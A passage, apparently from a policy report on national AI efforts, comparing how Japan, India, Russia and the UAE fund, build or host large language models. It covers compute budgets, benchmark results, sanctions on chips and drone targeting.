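The stake could well be a better investment than a Japanese model. If the leading laboratories earn most of the profits from AI, a shareholder gets part of them without catching up technically. But the profits would go to SoftBank's shareholders, and would reach the rest of Japan mainly through taxes and any investments SoftBank made there.

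A Japanese company's minority stake in OpenAI does not secure Japan's access to its models, because OpenAI must obey American export orders whoever owns its shares. Nor does the stake teach Japanese engineers how to train a model. For a government worried about being cut off, investing in a leading foreign developer therefore complements building models at home but can't replace it.

The combination creates a conflict of interest. SoftBank earns money when Japanese companies choose OpenAI, and it helps direct the national project meant to give them an alternative. Its influence on the project may be considerable, because Tamba came from SoftBank. Stan writes that he has left the company, while 新浪网's *日企Noetra CEO直言：公司是日本AI突围最后的机会* (2026) describes him as still an executive there. Noetra's focus on robots reduces the conflict for now, since OpenAI's business in Japan is mostly office software.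 But SoftBank would have less reason than the other members to push for a strong general-purpose Japanese model.

### Looking for partners

Japan is also looking for allies among countries in a similar position. According to the South China Morning Post's *Japan courts India, Malaysia to escape US-China AI duopoly* (2026), Japan wants to rely less on American and Chinese companies and to find foreign customers for Japanese ones. The American restrictions on Anthropic's models made the first aim more urgent.

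Japan's arrangement with India is the furthest along. The two governments opened a regular dialogue on AI in April 2026, and in early July their prime ministers, Sanae Takaichi and Narendra Modi, agreed to cooperate more closely on data centres and semiconductors. Japan and France held their first high-level AI talks in Paris in June, with SoftBank and Sakana AI present, and discussed working together in developing countries. Japan also hopes to partner with Malaysia.

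If Japan lost access to an American model, none of these countries could replace it, because none has a frontier developer and all buy their best chips from the same American companies. India and Malaysia can offer a larger market. A Japanese model sold only in Japan has to recover its costs from a shrinking population, while its American and Chinese competitors sell worldwide. But foreign buyers would need a reason to choose it over a free Chinese model, and Japan's best chance of giving them one is probably to sell the model with a Japanese robot.

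## India: shared computing power for many small teams

India, like Japan, subsidizes computing time for many developers, but it rents the chips through a single national pool. The cabinet approved the programme, the IndiaAI Mission, in March 2024. It has a budget of 103.7 billion rupees (about $1.2 billion) over five years for computing power, data, training and domestic models. South Korea plans to spend almost three times as much on its frontier programme alone.

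### A pool of rented chips

The Indian government takes bids from data centre and cloud companies to supply the chips rather than buying them, and approved developers use them at a subsidized price. The mission originally aimed for 10,000 GPUs, the type of chip used for most AI work. *India Pushes to Build Indigenous AI* reports that the first offers, in early 2025, came to 19,000, including 13,000 H100s. By June 2026 the pool had more than 45,000, according to ZDNet Korea. Even if all of them were H100s, they would provide only about 0.2 percent of the world's AI computing power, based on Epoch AI's estimates for the end of 2025.

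Indian developers may not get all of this capacity. Business Standard's *Successful GPU bidders likely to offer compute capacity to global firms* (2026) reports that 14 companies have won bids to supply the mission and are likely to seek customers abroad too.

In January 2025, ten days after DeepSeek released R1, the IT ministry invited proposals for Indian models. It received 506 and had chosen 20 by August 2026. Many applicants wanted to build something other than a chatbot. *Sarvam AI to Open‑Source IndiaAI Mission's Foundational LLMs*, in Outlook Business, reported an early count of 43 proposals for large language models. The chosen projects include a 14-billion-parameter voice model from Gnani.ai and two models from ZenteiQ, with 2 and 5 billion parameters, that can run on a phone without an internet connection.

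The IT minister, Ashwini Vaishnaw, said these teams' goal was "to be among the best in the world in their chosen fields", as quoted in Outlook Business' *Gan AI, Gnan AI, Soket AI Selected by Govt*. Analytics India Magazine's *With 34000 GPUs, IndiaAI Mission Backs Soket AI, Gnani.ai, Gan.AI* gives the aim as a place in the global top five in each team's sector. The government did not ask the teams to match the best general-purpose models. A small team has a better chance of reaching the top five in its sector than of meeting South Korea's 95 percent target, though this depends on how narrowly it defines the sector.

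### What $27 million buys

Soket AI, a Bengaluru company with about 20 employees, shows how the support works. It was founded in 2019 and turned to language models after ChatGPT appeared, but most investors wanted it to build applications on existing models instead. In December 2026 it announced a $27 million funding round, with most of the money coming from the government.

| Source | Amount |
|---|---|
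| Public: computing power | $17.6 million |
| Public: data storage | $1.8 million |
| Public: cash | $1.6 million |
| Private investors | $6.0 million |
| Total | $27.0 million |

The government can convert 60 percent of its contribution into shares, and the rest is a grant. The computing support is 1,536 H100s for a year, or about 13.5 million chip-hours. This works out at $1.31 per chip-hour, well below the $2 that DeepSeek assumed for V3.

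Soket used the chips to train EKA-1, which the mission presented in November 2026. The model has 26.3 billion parameters, of which about 3.6 billion are active, and Soket pretrained it on 6.5 trillion tokens. By the usual rule of thumb:

6 × 3.6 billion × 6.5 trillion ≈ 1.4 × 10²³ operations

That is about half of what OpenAI used for GPT-3 in 2020. Soket AI's *EKA-1 Technical Report* puts the final run at about 794,000 chip-hours on 896 chips, which is 37 days of continuous use. The company says that run cost $2 million to $3 million and the whole project, including experiments, cost $10 million to $12 million. The final run accounted for between a sixth and a third of the total cost, a similar share to that for GPT-3 and Meta's copy of it.

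The run made poor use of its chips. Soket got about 1.8 × 10¹⁷ useful operations out of each chip-hour, while SK Telecom's plan for A.X K1 assumed almost eight times as many on chips with the same arithmetic speed. Part of the difference comes from EKA-1's design, because small experts leave chips idle more of the time, and the rule of thumb leaves out some of the work. A team of 20 also has less time to tune its software than a phone company's research department.

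EKA-1 is cheap to run. Only six of its 52 layers process all the earlier text, so long answers slow it down very little. When 100 users each request a 64,000-token answer, it produces text about three times as fast as Sarvam 30B, an Indian model of similar size. Soket also built a tokenizer for Indian languages, which matters because tokenizers designed for English split Hindi or Tamil into many short tokens, and users pay for models by the token. On the ten most widely spoken Indian languages, EKA-1 needs 69 percent fewer tokens than Alibaba's Qwen3.

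EKA-1's quality is harder to judge. Soket reports that it scored 95.1 percent on HumanEval, a short programming test, the highest of eight models. But Soket gives the Chinese model GLM-4.7-Flash only 41.5 percent, while Sarvam AI's *Open-Sourcing Sarvam 30B and 105B* lists it at 96.3. A gap that large must come from how the two companies ran the test, so EKA-1's first place means little. Soket had also not yet trained EKA-1 with reinforcement learning or published scores for the multi-step office and software tasks it is meant for.

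EKA-1 is open-weight and small enough to run on a recent laptop. The company hopes to sell to banks, defence organizations and others that cannot send their data abroad, and is already working with some of them. According to 中财网's *印度政府2700万重金支持 Soket本土AI模型突围* (2026), the company has no paying customers yet.

### Sarvam and BharatGen

Sarvam AI, also from Bengaluru, was the first company the mission chose. It got access to 4,096 H100s for six months, with a subsidy of 987 million rupees (about $11 million). In March 2026 it released two open-weight models trained from scratch in India. The other prominent developer is BharatGen, a public consortium led by the Indian Institute of Technology Bombay. *Agaram 2.5B* (2026), a paper on a small Tamil model, describes BharatGen's Param2 as a mixture-of-experts model for English and the 22 languages listed in India's constitution.

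| Model | Total parameters | Active parameters | Training tokens | Training compute | Artificial Analysis score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sarvam 105B | 106 billion | about 10 billion | 12 trillion | 7 × 10²³ | 18 |
| Sarvam 30B | 32 billion | 2.4 billion | 16 trillion | 2 × 10²³ | 12 |
| EKA-1 | 26 billion | 3.6 billion | 6.5 trillion | 1.4 × 10²³ | – |
| Param2 | 17 billion | 2.4 billion | – | – | – |

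Even Sarvam's larger model took less than half as much computation as South Korea's A.X K2. On Sarvam's own list of benchmarks, it looks about as good as the best foreign open models of its size. It scores 90.6 percent on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, and 78.7 percent on PhD-level science, compared with 90.0 and 80.1 percent for OpenAI's open-weight GPT-OSS-120B. But *Sarvam 105B and Sarvam 30B* (2026), by the independent testing company Artificial Analysis, gives Sarvam's model 18 points on the company's index and OpenAI's 33.

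Like DeepSeek's V4 Pro, Sarvam 105B falls further behind on long practical tasks. It completed 1.5 percent of a set of difficult command-line tasks, while GLM-4.5-Air, a Chinese model of the same size, completed 20.5 percent. Sarvam 105B also tends to make up an answer when it should decline to answer. Sarvam reports a score of 45 percent on SWE-bench Verified, the test of fixing real software bugs. Anthropic had reported 49 percent for a Claude model in October 2024, so Sarvam was more than 16 months behind on this test.

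The new models are still a clear improvement on Sarvam M, the company's earlier adaptation of a French model, which scored 8. That does not show that training from scratch was better than adapting an existing model, because a team could have started from GPT-OSS-120B, a far stronger base that was free to download.

Sarvam uses the 30B model in Samvaad, its platform for automated conversations with customers, and the 105B model in an assistant called Indus. Investors have been more enthusiastic than the benchmark results would suggest. In June 2026 the company raised $234 million at a valuation of $1.5 billion, according to CNA's *Indian AI model developer Sarvam raises US$234 million* (2026). The Indian IT company HCLTech invested $150 million of that and will work with Sarvam on models for HCLTech's clients worldwide. The partnership gives Sarvam a way to reach business customers even if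 its models are not the strongest available.

BharatGen intends its models for public services such as education, health care and farming. There is less evidence on how good they are. Soket included Param2 when it compared the speed of different models, but not when it compared their scores.

### Are they better in Indian languages?

The usual argument for Indian models is that foreign ones handle Indian languages badly. Sarvam tested this by translating 110 questions into 22 languages and writing them in both the native script and the Latin script, which many Indians use to type their language. It used Google's Gemini 3 to compare pairs of answers for fluency, correct script, usefulness and length. On average, Sarvam 105B won 90 percent of the comparisons and Sarvam 30B won 89 percent.

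Soket's results on two other tests are much less favourable. MILU consists of exam-style questions in Indian languages, and XQuAD-IN contains questions about a given passage.

| Model | MILU | XQuAD-IN |
|---|---|---|
| Muse-Glimmer | 72.6 | 90.2 |
| Gemma 4 (Google) | 69.6 | 89.7 |
| Qwen3.8 (Alibaba) | 57.4 | 80.2 |
| EKA-1 | 49.9 | 86.0 |
| GPT-OSS-20B (OpenAI) | 49.3 | 86.8 |
| GLM-4.7-Flash (Z.ai) | 48.5 | 84.6 |
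| Sarvam 30B | 48.3 | 62.6 |
| Nemotron 3 Nano (Nvidia) | 45.0 | 64.2 |

Both Indian models score well below the leading foreign ones on MILU. Soket's HumanEval figures give reason to distrust the scores it reports for rivals, but the error on HumanEval seems to have made rivals look worse, and two of them still have the top scores on MILU. The two companies' findings are compatible if Sarvam's models write Indian languages more naturally but are weaker on factual knowledge. Natural language may matter more for a bank's telephone assistant, while knowledge may matter more for a pupil preparing for an exam.

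Foreign developers are also putting more effort into Indian languages. *Nemotron 3.5 Super and Lightning* (2026) describes how Nvidia used a Google model to translate English documents into 22 Indian languages, producing about 2.8 trillion tokens of training text, almost a quarter the size of Sarvam 105B's entire training set. Translated text keeps the subjects and assumptions of the English originals, so Indian developers could still have an advantage in local knowledge.

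They have not yet reached many of the people who need them most. Shaastra, a magazine of the Indian Institute of Technology Madras, describes a community worker who speaks Ho, a tribal language, and could not find a translation model that could give the Hindi word for a mushroom called *gein*. Ho is not one of the 22 listed languages, so a model that covers all of them may still not help her.

### Frontier models or applications

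Indians were arguing about whether to build large models well before the American access order of June 2026 made the question more urgent. In Delhi in June 2023, the investor Rajan Anandan asked OpenAI's Sam Altman whether a small Indian team with $10 million could build a substantial model. Altman said it was "totally hopeless" to compete with OpenAI in building such models, but that Indians should try anyway. Soket has now spent about $10 million and built a useful small model, but has come nowhere near competing with OpenAI.

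Nandan Nilekani of Infosys, who led the creation of India's digital identity system, is the best-known advocate of focusing on applications. He has argued that India should leave the expensive general models to American companies, use those models to generate training data, and quickly build small models for Indian needs. N. Chandrasekaran of the Tata group takes a similar view. Falling prices have strengthened their case, since a country that waits for a capability to become cheap can spend its money on getting hospitals and small businesses to use it.

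Aravind Srinivas, the Indian-born head of the American company Perplexity, said in January 2025 that Nilekani was wrong to steer Indians away from learning to train models, and that the country should do both. Soket's founder, Abhishek Upperwal, says national autonomy will depend on a country's "ability to build and control its own intelligence" (Business Standard's *IndiaAI Mission leads $27 million seed round in Soket AI* (2026)). According to 金融界's *印度Sarvam AI，宣布研发万亿级的T级AI大模型，预计半年内完成* (2026), Sarvam wants India to produce the tokens it consumes, so that Indians do not give foreign companies both their money and their data.

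The data part of that argument supports running models in India, which anyone can do with downloaded weights. Srinivas's point about skills is stronger, but a country can acquire those skills with models the size of EKA-1, without paying for a frontier model.

The two sides differ less in practice than in the debate. Sarvam's co-founder Pratyush Kumar predicts in Business Standard's *India will lead in AI adoption, scale over next decade* (2026) that India will lead in using AI, with financial services creating much of the demand. The IndiaAI Mission pays for small models as well as larger ones. It also supports 500 doctoral students, 5,000 postgraduates and 8,000 undergraduates, according to the government's Press Information Bureau. Ding emphasizes engineering skills, so he would probably consider this student support the best part of the budget.

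### American partners at the Delhi summit

India presented its new models at the AI Impact Summit in New Delhi in February 2026. BharatGen announced what it called the country's first multimodal large language model (one that handles more than text), and Sarvam showed its two models. In the best-known photograph of the event, Prime Minister Narendra Modi raises his arms while holding hands with Altman and Google's Sundar Pichai. The Innovator's *Sovereignty In The Age Of AI* uses the photograph to illustrate that no country is self-sufficient.

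The article cites a Brookings Institution report that finds India's public digital services depend heavily on cloud companies such as Amazon, Google and Microsoft. The national pool has the same weakness, because its chip suppliers (Nvidia, Intel, AMD, Amazon and Google) must all obey American export rules. Sarvam depended on Nvidia for software and engineering help as well as chips. According to Nvidia, Sarvam used its software for pretraining and reinforcement learning, and engineers from both companies worked together to make the finished models run faster.

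The pool protects India against a sudden cut-off, but India would struggle to expand it without American suppliers. The Indian Institute of Technology Madras is designing a processor that it expects to be ready by 2028, but one design would not replace tens of thousands of Nvidia's chips.

### The trillion-parameter plans

Both companies intend to build far larger models in 2027. Soket wants to release a model with 120 billion parameters in the first quarter and attempt one with more than a trillion in the second half of the year. The smaller model is already late, since Soket promised it when the mission selected the company in 2025. In July 2026 Sarvam said it would finish a trillion-parameter model within six months, to compete with the world's leading models in programming, cybersecurity and science. Kanchwala reports in *Sarvam Bets Big On India's AI Future With Trillion-Parameter Model*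 that the company plans to charge a fifth of what its global rivals do.

Neither company has announced the number of active parameters or training tokens for these models. The table shows calculations for three possible designs on Soket's 1,536 chips, first at the speed SK Telecom planned for A.X K1 and then at the speed of EKA-1's final run.

| Possible model | Active parameters × tokens | Training compute | At SK Telecom's planned speed | At EKA-1's speed |
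|---|---|---|---|---|
| 120 billion parameters | 10 billion × 12 trillion | 7 × 10²³ | 14 days | 110 days |
| 1 trillion, modest | 32 billion × 15 trillion | 3 × 10²⁴ | 58 days | 15 months |
| 1.6 trillion, like V4 Pro | 49 billion × 33 trillion | 10²⁵ | 6 months | 4 years |

Soket could train the 120-billion-parameter model at either speed. A trillion-parameter model is realistic only if the company gets many more chips or learns to use its chips much better, which would be easier if the model had larger experts. Soket is in talks to raise over $200 million. At $3 per chip-hour, the V4 Pro-sized training run would cost about $21 million at the higher speed and $165 million at the lower one, excluding experiments.

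Sarvam is better placed. If it again had 4,096 H100s and reached SK Telecom's planned speed, it could complete a training run the size of V4 Pro's in about 75 days, and the $234 million it raised would cover the cost. But it would finish in early 2027, while DeepSeek had finished by April 2026. A larger model also would not necessarily fix the weaknesses that Artificial Analysis found, since other models the size of Sarvam 105B did far better. In South Korea's national contest, the largest of the four models got the lowest score.

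The national pool could support a bigger training run. If all 45,000 chips were H100s and worked on a single model for 75 days, they would carry out about 10²⁶ operations. Most of Anthropic's 2026 models were trained with fewer than 10²⁶. The government would have to suspend nearly every other project to do this, and no Indian team has yet run a job on more than a fraction of those chips. In Evertiq's *Soket AI raises $27M seed round to build frontier AI from India* (2026), Soket's co-founder Mayank Singh calls reaching the frontier "a long journey" and EKA-1 an early step. His description is more realistic than the timelines for the trillion-parameter models.

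## Russia: building models under sanctions

Russia has strong mathematicians and, since Putin said in 2017 that whoever leads in AI will rule the world, a reputation for ambition in the field. It has few advanced chips because the United States and its allies banned their sale to Russia after the invasion of Ukraine in February 2022. Russian developers have still built models about as large as South Korea's. These models are probably more than a year behind the frontier, but the developers mostly cite scores from tests they ran themselves.

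### Sber and Yandex

The two main developers are Sber, the state-controlled bank that leads the country's AI effort, and Yandex, its largest internet company.

| Model | Developer | Total parameters | Active parameters | Starting point | Weights released |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GigaChat 3 Ultra (2025) | Sber | 702 billion | 36 billion | From scratch | Yes |
| GigaChat 3.5 Ultra (2026) | Sber | 432 billion | 28 billion | Sber's own base model | Yes |
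| GigaChat 4 (November 2026) | Sber | – | – | – | Yes |
| Alice AI LLM (2025) | Yandex | Hundreds of billions | – | Existing open weights | No |

Sber wrote on its developer page, salute-developers' *GigaChat 3 Ultra & Lightning*, that it had trained these models "without relying on foreign base weights". The larger model is almost the same size as DeepSeek's V3 and borrows from its design, which sanctions do little to prevent.

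Sber changed the design for the next version, GigaChat 3.5 Ultra. According to its download page, the model combines DeepSeek's method of compressing memory with fixed-size memory layers like those in Upstage's Solar Open 2. It needs about a quarter of its predecessor's memory per token. Sber also published intermediate versions from the training run, which makes it easier for outsiders to check that Sber trained the model itself.

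According to LLM Reference's database entry *Alice AI Models by Yandex*, Yandex built Alice AI LLM by starting from open-source weights and training them much further. Yandex hasn't released the resulting weights, so outsiders can't compare them with the originals.

### How good are they?

The most detailed scores are Sber's own, for GigaChat 3.5 Ultra.

| Test | GigaChat 3.1 Ultra | GigaChat 3.5 Ultra | DeepSeek V3.2 |
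|---|---|---|---|
| Fixing software bugs (SWE-bench Verified) | 8.6 | 42.6 | 44.8 |
| Command-line tasks (Terminal-Bench 2) | 9.0 | 13.5 | 29.2 |
| Broad knowledge (MMLU-Pro) | 73.6 | 75.7 | 81.1 |
| Russian factual questions (RubQ) | 76.1 | 81.0 | 78.3 |
| Mixed Russian tasks (MERA) | 71.2 | 67.3 | 61.7 |
| Average of all 15 tests | 46.2 | 60.1 | 61.0 |

On average, GigaChat 3.5 Ultra, released around the middle of 2026, nearly equals DeepSeek V3.2, which came out in December 2025. The best Chinese models were about eight months behind the American ones at that time by Epoch AI's measure, so even by Sber's figures, Russia was more than a year behind the United States. GigaChat did worst on the command-line tasks, with less than half of DeepSeek's score. Models behind the frontier often do worst on long practical work. On SWE-bench Verified, GigaChat scored slightly below Sarvam's 105B, an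 Indian model a quarter of its size, though the two companies ran the test separately.

Sber's model beats DeepSeek's on both Russian tests in the table, but Sber belongs to the organization that hosts one of them. MERA, a Russian benchmark, has a public leaderboard on the website of the AI Alliance, an association of Russian companies. Alexander Vedyakhin, Sber's second-in-command, chairs the association's supervisory board. This doesn't mean that the scores are wrong, and the newer GigaChat does worse on MERA than the older one, which would be unlikely if the test were rigged in Sber's favor. Still, Sber's membership is a reason to seek an independent evaluation.

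In September 2026 Sber added a version that reasons at length before answering, and on 26 November it presented GigaChat 4. Sber told CNews that the model can work for several hours without help, planning a complicated task, carrying it out, checking the result and correcting mistakes (*Сбербанк представил GigaChat 4*, 2026). It compared this ability to that of the world's leading models. The announcement is Sber's description of its own product, and working for hours does not mean the model finishes the task correctly.

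Yandex made narrower claims in May 2026, when it said that a smaller model, Alice AI LLM Flash, beat OpenAI's GPT-5.4 mini in 56 percent of comparisons on business tasks, and in 73 percent of those involving conversation (www1.ru's *Yandex challenges GPT* (2026)). GPT-5.4 mini was one of OpenAI's cheaper models, so the comparison does little to show how far Yandex was from the frontier.

There is better outside evidence that Russians use these products. *消失的大国* (2026), a column on the Chinese site 凤凰网, cites a ranking by the American investment firm a16z in which Yandex's browser, which includes the Alice assistant, had 71 million monthly users. The column attributes much of the browser's growth to sanctions, which removed Western competitors, so a Russian company can lead its home market without being near the frontier.

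### Chips from before the war, and after

Yandex and Sber built Russia's best-known AI supercomputers before the main sanctions, using Nvidia's A100 and the older V100. Yandex's three machines have about 3,800 A100s, with roughly the raw computing power of 1,200 H100s. The fastest of the three has since dropped out of the top hundred on the TOP500 list of the world's supercomputers.

That is enough for a training run on the Korean scale. If Sber trained GigaChat 3.5 Ultra on 12 trillion tokens, about as many as Motif and Upstage used, the rule of thumb gives:

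6 × 28 billion × 12 trillion ≈ 2 × 10²⁴ operations

If 1,200 H100s ran at the speed SK Telecom planned for A.X K1, they would take less than two months to do this. They would take about seven years to perform 10²⁶ operations, the upper limit for most of Anthropic's 2026 models.

Sber evidently has access to newer chips too. It trained GigaChat 3.5 Ultra entirely with 8-bit numbers, a format the A100 can't process directly. The MERA entry for the previous version also lists 32 H100s as the test hardware. Nvidia only began shipping the H100 after the sanctions took effect, so Sber must have obtained such chips through intermediaries or used them in another country.

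Imports through third countries are expensive and limited. Kontur's *Russia’s AI industry fuels the war*, a study by a Ukrainian think tank, puts the price of sanctioned electronics at double the pre-war level and estimates that about $4 billion worth of export-controlled chips of all kinds have reached Russia since 2022, mostly through China. But Atlantic Council's *Russia wants to sell ‘sovereign AI’ abroad. Here’s what it’s really selling* cites a Wall Street Journal report that imports of graphics processors and other AI-related chips in 2024 were 84 percent below the pre-war level. The figure omits some shipments through third countries, so the real drop was smaller. Both findings can be true, because ordinary chips for missiles and radios are much easier to smuggle than thousands of matching AI processors.

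China is the obvious alternative supplier. In May 2026 Sber said it was looking for Chinese chips to run GigaChat. It will have to compete for them with Chinese companies, which already want more chips than Huawei can make.

In October 2026, Ukrainian drones struck Sber and Yandex sites that accounted for about 11 percent of Russia's data centre capacity, according to The Moscow Times' *Russia’s AI Ambitions Take a Hit With Ukrainian Data Center Strikes* (2026). Most services soon came back, but full repairs could take six months, and Yandex permanently lost about 3 percent of the affected customers' cloud data. Russia cannot move its AI infrastructure out of range because it insists on keeping it on its own territory.

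### The people who left

More than 100,000 technology professionals have left Russia since 2022, according to Gateway House, an Indian think tank. That figure covers the whole industry, so the number who could train a large model must be far smaller. But a team for such a model may have only a few dozen people, so losing even a few hundred specialists would matter.

Some of those who left Russia now do AI work abroad that they could not have done at home. Arkady Volozh, the founder of Yandex, set up Nebius, a Dutch-based company with a multi-billion-dollar contract to supply Microsoft with AI computing power. Kiselev (2026) argues in *Russia Is Not Even a Contender in the Global AI Race* that no company based in Russia could have won such a contract, partly because of sanctions and partly because no global corporation wants to expose its data to the Russian state.

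Kiselev thinks the main problem is older than the war. Russia's spending on research and development has barely changed as a share of the economy since 2010, and in 2023 it was 0.94 percent, compared with 2.6 percent in China. He blames weak property rights and a small ruling circle. He also quotes the historian Loren Graham, who told Russian executives in 2016 that they wanted "the milk without the cow," meaning technology without the institutions that produce it.

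His argument explains why Russian inventors often fail to build large companies. But he goes too far in claiming that states ruled by a few people are destined for technological stagnation. China is such a state, yet it has the best developers outside the United States. It also has many competing companies, a huge home market and far more capital than Russia. Russia would still lack these advantages if the sanctions ended.

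### What the state wants

Russia adopted a national AI strategy in 2019 and revised it in February 2024. The revised version aims for 1 exaflop (10¹⁸ operations a second) of supercomputer power by 2030, up from 0.073 in 2022. The 2022 figure matches the combined speed of the Russian machines on the TOP500 list, which measures high-precision scientific arithmetic. By that measure, Microsoft's Eagle supercomputer reached 0.56 exaflops with 14,400 H100s. Russia's target therefore equals about 26,000 H100s, just over half as many chips as India had in its national pool in June 2026.

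Putin has paid more attention to domestic models since then. In November 2025 he called for a national task force on generative AI, arguing that reliance on foreign models threatened Russia's sovereignty. A year later, at Sber's annual AI conference, he said that Russia was betting on sovereign foundation models (ПРАЙМ, *Россия делает ставку на суверенные фундаментальные модели ИИ, заявил Путин*, 2026). He also proposed a new version of the strategy that would run to 2036 (Шилова, *Путин выступил на конференции «Путешествие в мир искусственного интеллекта». Главное*, 2026).

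Headlines from the same day in Ведомости's *Что сказал Путин о стратегии развития ИИ, суверенных моделях и запретах* (2026) report that Putin warned against letting others cut Russia off from AI technology, and said that AI could help make up for the country's shortage of people. He also wanted private investors to help the state build data centres quickly, and more nuclear plants to power them. His aims now sound much like those of South Korea or India, with less emphasis on leading the world than in 2017.

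A law that Putin signed on 26 July 2026 defines two kinds of approved model. According to the Atlantic Council, a "sovereign" model must be fully reproducible and remain under a Russian developer's control throughout its life. A "national" model may include foreign components with open licences. Both must run in Russian-owned data centres inside the country. These conditions don't cover who made the chips. GigaChat could probably qualify as sovereign, while Alice could qualify only as national if its original weights were foreign. The detailed rules take effect in March 2027.

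The state oil company Rosneft questioned whether such models were feasible in its comments on the draft plan, according to United24 Media's *Inside Russia’s “Sovereign AI” Plan*, a Ukrainian report.

Approved models must also conform to "traditional Russian spiritual and moral values", which lets the state influence their answers. A 2025 study cited by the Atlantic Council found that GigaChat and YandexGPT often refused to answer sensitive questions. Such control is a reason for the state to want Russian models even if foreign ones are better, but it may also make them less attractive to users who have a choice. In December 2025 the technology entrepreneur Igor Ashmanov warned Putin's human rights council that officials were using superior Western models in their daily work and would leak state secrets that way (Jamestown's *Kremlin Adapting Western Chips for Military AI*).

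### Partners and customers

Russia also hopes to sell its models abroad. Vedyakhin told Reuters in June 2026 that Sber was looking at countries in Africa, Asia, Latin America and Oceania that want their own AI but can't afford to develop it. He said the first systems might be slower and less advanced than the best foreign ones, but would be cheaper and easier to adapt. Russia can look for buyers through an AI alliance with members in the BRICS group of large emerging economies, which includes China and India.

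Buyers that rented a service hosted in Moscow would depend on a Russian supplier instead of an American one, and their data would come under Russian law. Buyers that wanted to download a model's weights could get a stronger Chinese model for free, so Sber would have to compete on support, price or willingness to build in local censorship.

China competes in this market but is also Russia's best hope for chips. So far, its most useful contribution to Russian AI may be the designs and models that Chinese companies publish openly.

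### AI on the battlefield

A country can do well in military AI without a frontier model, because most AI in drones is unrelated to chatbots. A pilot usually steers an attack drone by radio, and the enemy tries to jam the signal before the drone hits its target. If the drone carries a small image-recognition model, the pilot can select a vehicle from a distance and let the software steer the rest of the way. The model only has to recognize a few kinds of object and run on a cheap onboard computer. Video from the front is more useful for training it than trillions of tokens of text.

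Kontur identified 106 Russian companies and institutions working on AI, 34 of which develop it for drones, ground robots or weapons. It found that several Russian drones, including the Lancet, the V2U and newer versions of the Geran, have target recognition or automatic final guidance. It also found software that lets drones navigate without satellite signals. Russian developers are also working on swarms, in which many drones coordinate, but Kontur found no record of their use in combat.

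Sources disagree on how far this autonomy goes. On 6 July 2026 a Russian drone killed three civilians in Zaporizhzhia. Ukrainian investigators told The New York Times that no human had picked its final target, according to Meduza's *Forget ‘The Terminator’* (2026). *How Russia Developed the First Killer AI Drone* (Dubow, 2026) treats the strike as a historic first. Yet Kontur wrote three months later that it knew of no fully autonomous drones. The disagreement may partly be over what counts as fully autonomous, since people still chose to launch the drone and where to send it. Both accounts come from Ukraine, which has an interest in how the world sees Russian weapons but can also examine the wreckage.

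Ukraine uses the same methods. Kateryna Bondar of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, reported in 2025 that automatic guidance had raised the share of Ukrainian drones hitting their targets from 10–20 percent to about 70–80 percent. The estimate draws on information from people involved in the programme and covers only drones with this equipment, so it is probably optimistic.

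Ukraine achieved this without a large model of its own. It chose to adapt Google's Gemma for its national language model, while Sber was training GigaChat from scratch. There is no sign that Sber's greater effort has given Russia an advantage in drones.

Sanctions also work less well against this kind of AI. The drone that struck Zaporizhzhia carried a commercial Nvidia minicomputer that sanctions are meant to keep out of Russia. A smuggler can hide a few hundred such boards in ordinary cargo, and each one is useful by itself, whereas a training cluster needs thousands of matching chips, a network to connect them and a steady supply of spare parts.

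## Other states: spending, pooling and buying in

Most governments that spend money on AI buy chips, host American data centres, take shares in a company or adapt someone else's published model, rather than try to train a large model themselves. CNAS's index of sovereign AI projects is the widest count of these efforts and covers every country except the United States and China.

### What the global count includes

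A project must meet three criteria to enter the CNAS index. The government must have committed to it in a document such as a law or contract, and contributed something of value such as money, land or computing time. The project must explicitly aim to strengthen national security or the economy, or to protect a language or culture. It must also produce infrastructure, models or data. If an infrastructure project has a published budget, at least $2 million of it must be public money. The index excludes regulation, private ventures without state support, and contracts in which a ministry only buys access to a commercial model.

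By mid-2026 the CNAS index listed 184 projects in 67 countries, up from one in January 2023. Governments added 51 in the second half of 2025 and 41 in the first half of 2026, and four fifths of the newest projects are for infrastructure. Ten countries joined the index in 2026, including Ghana, Nepal and Papua New Guinea. But 40 percent of the countries in the index have only one project.

The projects also differ greatly in size. One French entry adds 112 chips to a national supercomputer, while Abu Dhabi's government cloud has more than 4,000. There are fewer than 184 independent efforts, because a programme that several European countries share gets one entry and a country that hosts part of it can get another.

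Investment is concentrated in fewer countries than projects are. According to CNAS, the ten largest spenders account for about 90 percent of all disclosed investment, and the United Arab Emirates and Japan alone account for nearly two thirds. Outside the top ten, a country's total rarely exceeds a few hundred million dollars.

These totals combine plans, signed contracts, approved budgets and money already paid, because official documents often don't distinguish between them. The totals therefore don't measure actual spending. The headline figure for Japan's support for Noetra, for example, is more than two and a half times what the government has firmly promised.

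Budgets also cover different things. Abu Dhabi's cloud has a budget of $3.54 billion, or almost $900,000 per chip, about three times what South Korea plans to pay per chip for its frontier programme. Much of Abu Dhabi's budget must therefore go to things other than chips. Other projects, such as South Korea's A.X K1, are missing from the totals because their governments published no amount, so the ranking of spenders partly reflects which governments publish figures.

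### The Gulf: from building models to hosting them

The UAE began by training its own models. In 2023 the Technology Innovation Institute, a government research centre in Abu Dhabi, released Falcon-40B, which displaced Meta's LLaMA at the top of a well-known ranking of open models, as Dale (2025), in *Sovereign AI in 2025*, recounts. The institute followed it that September with Falcon 180B, which it trained on 3.5 trillion tokens. By the usual rule of thumb:

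6 × 180 billion × 3.5 trillion ≈ 3.8 × 10²⁴ operations

The UAE's Falcon 180B took slightly more computation to train than DeepSeek used for V3 fifteen months later, and more than twice as much as SK Telecom used for A.X K2. It performed somewhere between GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, which was then six months old. Releasing a strong open model early gave the UAE no lasting advantage, because other developers soon released better ones for free.

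The country's largest project is now a data center campus for models developed by others. In May 2025 the American and Emirati presidents unveiled plans for the 5-gigawatt campus in Abu Dhabi, led by the Emirati company G42 (U.S. Department of Commerce's *UAE and US Presidents attend the unveiling of Phase 1* (2025)). The first phase, Stargate UAE, will have a capacity of 1 gigawatt and cost $30 billion. Its partners include OpenAI, Oracle and Nvidia, and its first 200 megawatts should start running in 2026, according to The Straits Times' *UAE revises AI data center plan after Iranian attacks, sources say* (2026).

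The first part of Stargate UAE, at 200 megawatts, could carry out 10²⁶ operations in a little over three weeks if it had as many chips per megawatt as the original Colossus cluster and each chip ran at the speed SK Telecom planned for A.X K1. The UAE will soon have enough hardware on its territory for a frontier training run, but it has no developer at that level to use it. Oracle's chairman, Larry Ellison, says the project is instead meant to connect every Emirati government agency and business to the world's most advanced models.

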